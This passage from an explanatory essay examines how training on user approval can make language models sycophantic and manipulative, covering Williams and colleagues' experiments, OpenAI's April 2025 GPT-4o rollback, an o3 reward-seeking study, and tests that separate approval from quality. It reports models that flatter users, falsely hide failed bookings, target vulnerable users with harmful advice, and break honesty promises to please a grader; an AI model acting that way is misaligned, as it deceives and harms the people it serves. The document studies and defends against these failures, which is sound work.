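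One objection is that no real person gave any of these labels. The simulation also artificially favoured bad behaviour, because the booking tool always failed and users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may also be easier to corrupt than a current one.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. The simulated feedback has to be realistic only for a small minority of users, since training on that minority's labels was enough to produce the behaviour. People often like agreement, judge advice before its consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. The researchers repeated the main experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour emerged in those models too. They add that deploying a model they suspected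 was harmful would have been unethical, and cite a study in which models learned to mislead human raters.

The reply is convincing about the incentive but less so about the scale of the risk. Real labels are sparse and noisy, whereas the simulation rated every conversation and trained on those with the most extreme ratings. Training on conversations of up to ten turns also produced no more harm than training on one or two, because it was too unstable. Later evidence from real users supports part of the argument. People rate sycophantic assistants highly in controlled studies, and in 2025 OpenAI released a model that had become more sycophantic after training that included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That case shows general flattery at a very large scale, but not that the model singled out vulnerable users.

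### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

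OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were supportive but disingenuous. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that besides flattering people, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

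Before release, the combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried it by hand said it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

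The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it was not independent of a reward based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI says such tests use measures like thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to please users should do well on all of these.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

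The episode is good evidence that ordinary release tests can miss this kind of failure. It is weaker evidence of how much harm thumbs-up and thumbs-down data does, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment, and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

### Tests that separate approval from quality

A useful test has to measure approval and quality separately, in situations where the two can come apart.

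#### Several training strengths

A developer can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training, or train several models with different drift penalties. Each one answers the same new prompts. The developer then estimates approval with a label predictor or a small live test, and measures quality with something that users' approval can't influence, such as a fact-check. The results might look like this:

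| KL divergence from the reference model | Predicted approval | Answers that pass the fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 66% |
| 5 | 74% | 70% |
| 10 | 79% | 68% |
| 20 | 84% | 61% |

A developer who tested only the last checkpoint would see higher approval and no loss of accuracy compared with the reference model. The full table shows that training too long lowered accuracy by 9 points. Williams and colleagues assumed a developer would choose the checkpoint with the highest approval, which here is the least accurate of the four trained models.

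With 400 answers per checkpoint, the margin of error for a difference between two checkpoints is about 7 points, so the developer could distinguish 70% from 61% but not from 68%. KL divergence is a suitable scale only within one training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

#### Results by user group

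The developer can give the model the same request from two users whose stored profiles differ in one respect. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and his wife asks for help with his anger. When his profile described someone open to feedback, the model encouraged him to explore the causes. When it described someone who believed the chatbot was infallible, the model told him that his staff were incompetent and that he should assert his dominance.

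Existing benchmarks can be adapted in the same way. In the comments on *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the researchers predicted that their models would score much worse if each benchmark prompt included the traits of a vulnerable user.

This works only if the developer knows which traits to vary, and the experiment with favourite colours shows that a model can use a trait nobody would think to test. Approval data can help find the relevant groups. If approval among 2% of users jumps from 20% to 90%, the overall rate rises by only 1.4 points, but a breakdown by group would show the jump. The developer could then read conversations from the groups with the largest gains. Some of these need to be long, since a model may identify a user's type only after several messages.

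#### Conflicts between approval and truth

Another test asks each factual question three times, with the user expressing no opinion, a correct one or a mistaken one. Suppose the reference model is right 80% of the time in all three cases. The fine-tuned model is right 90% of the time when the user is right and 55% when the user is wrong. If users are right on 90% of ordinary prompts, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on those prompts is

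$$0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 55\% = 86.5\%$$

On ordinary prompts it would seem to have become more accurate, when it had mostly learned to repeat what users already believed.

The same idea applies to pleasing an automated grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, did not use thumbs data but tested a late version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The model broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time when taught that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded honesty.

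#### Facts the user can't see

When a chatbot uses tools, the developer can see a record of what happened that the user can't. The developer can test the model by making a booking tool fail on purpose and comparing the model's message with the record. A good measure is how often the user ends the conversation knowing that the attempt failed. Counting only false confirmations would miss cases where the model talks the user out of booking. This test also reduces the need for an AI judge, which is useful because GPT-4o-mini often missed the subtler manipulation in the booking setting, even with access to the tool's error messages.

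The developer should keep some of these scenarios out of training and out of any filter applied to the training data, because a model trained against a particular test may learn to pass it the same way it learned to get a thumbs up. Carroll compares removing one manipulative behaviour at a time to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains and the behaviour can return in a subtler form.
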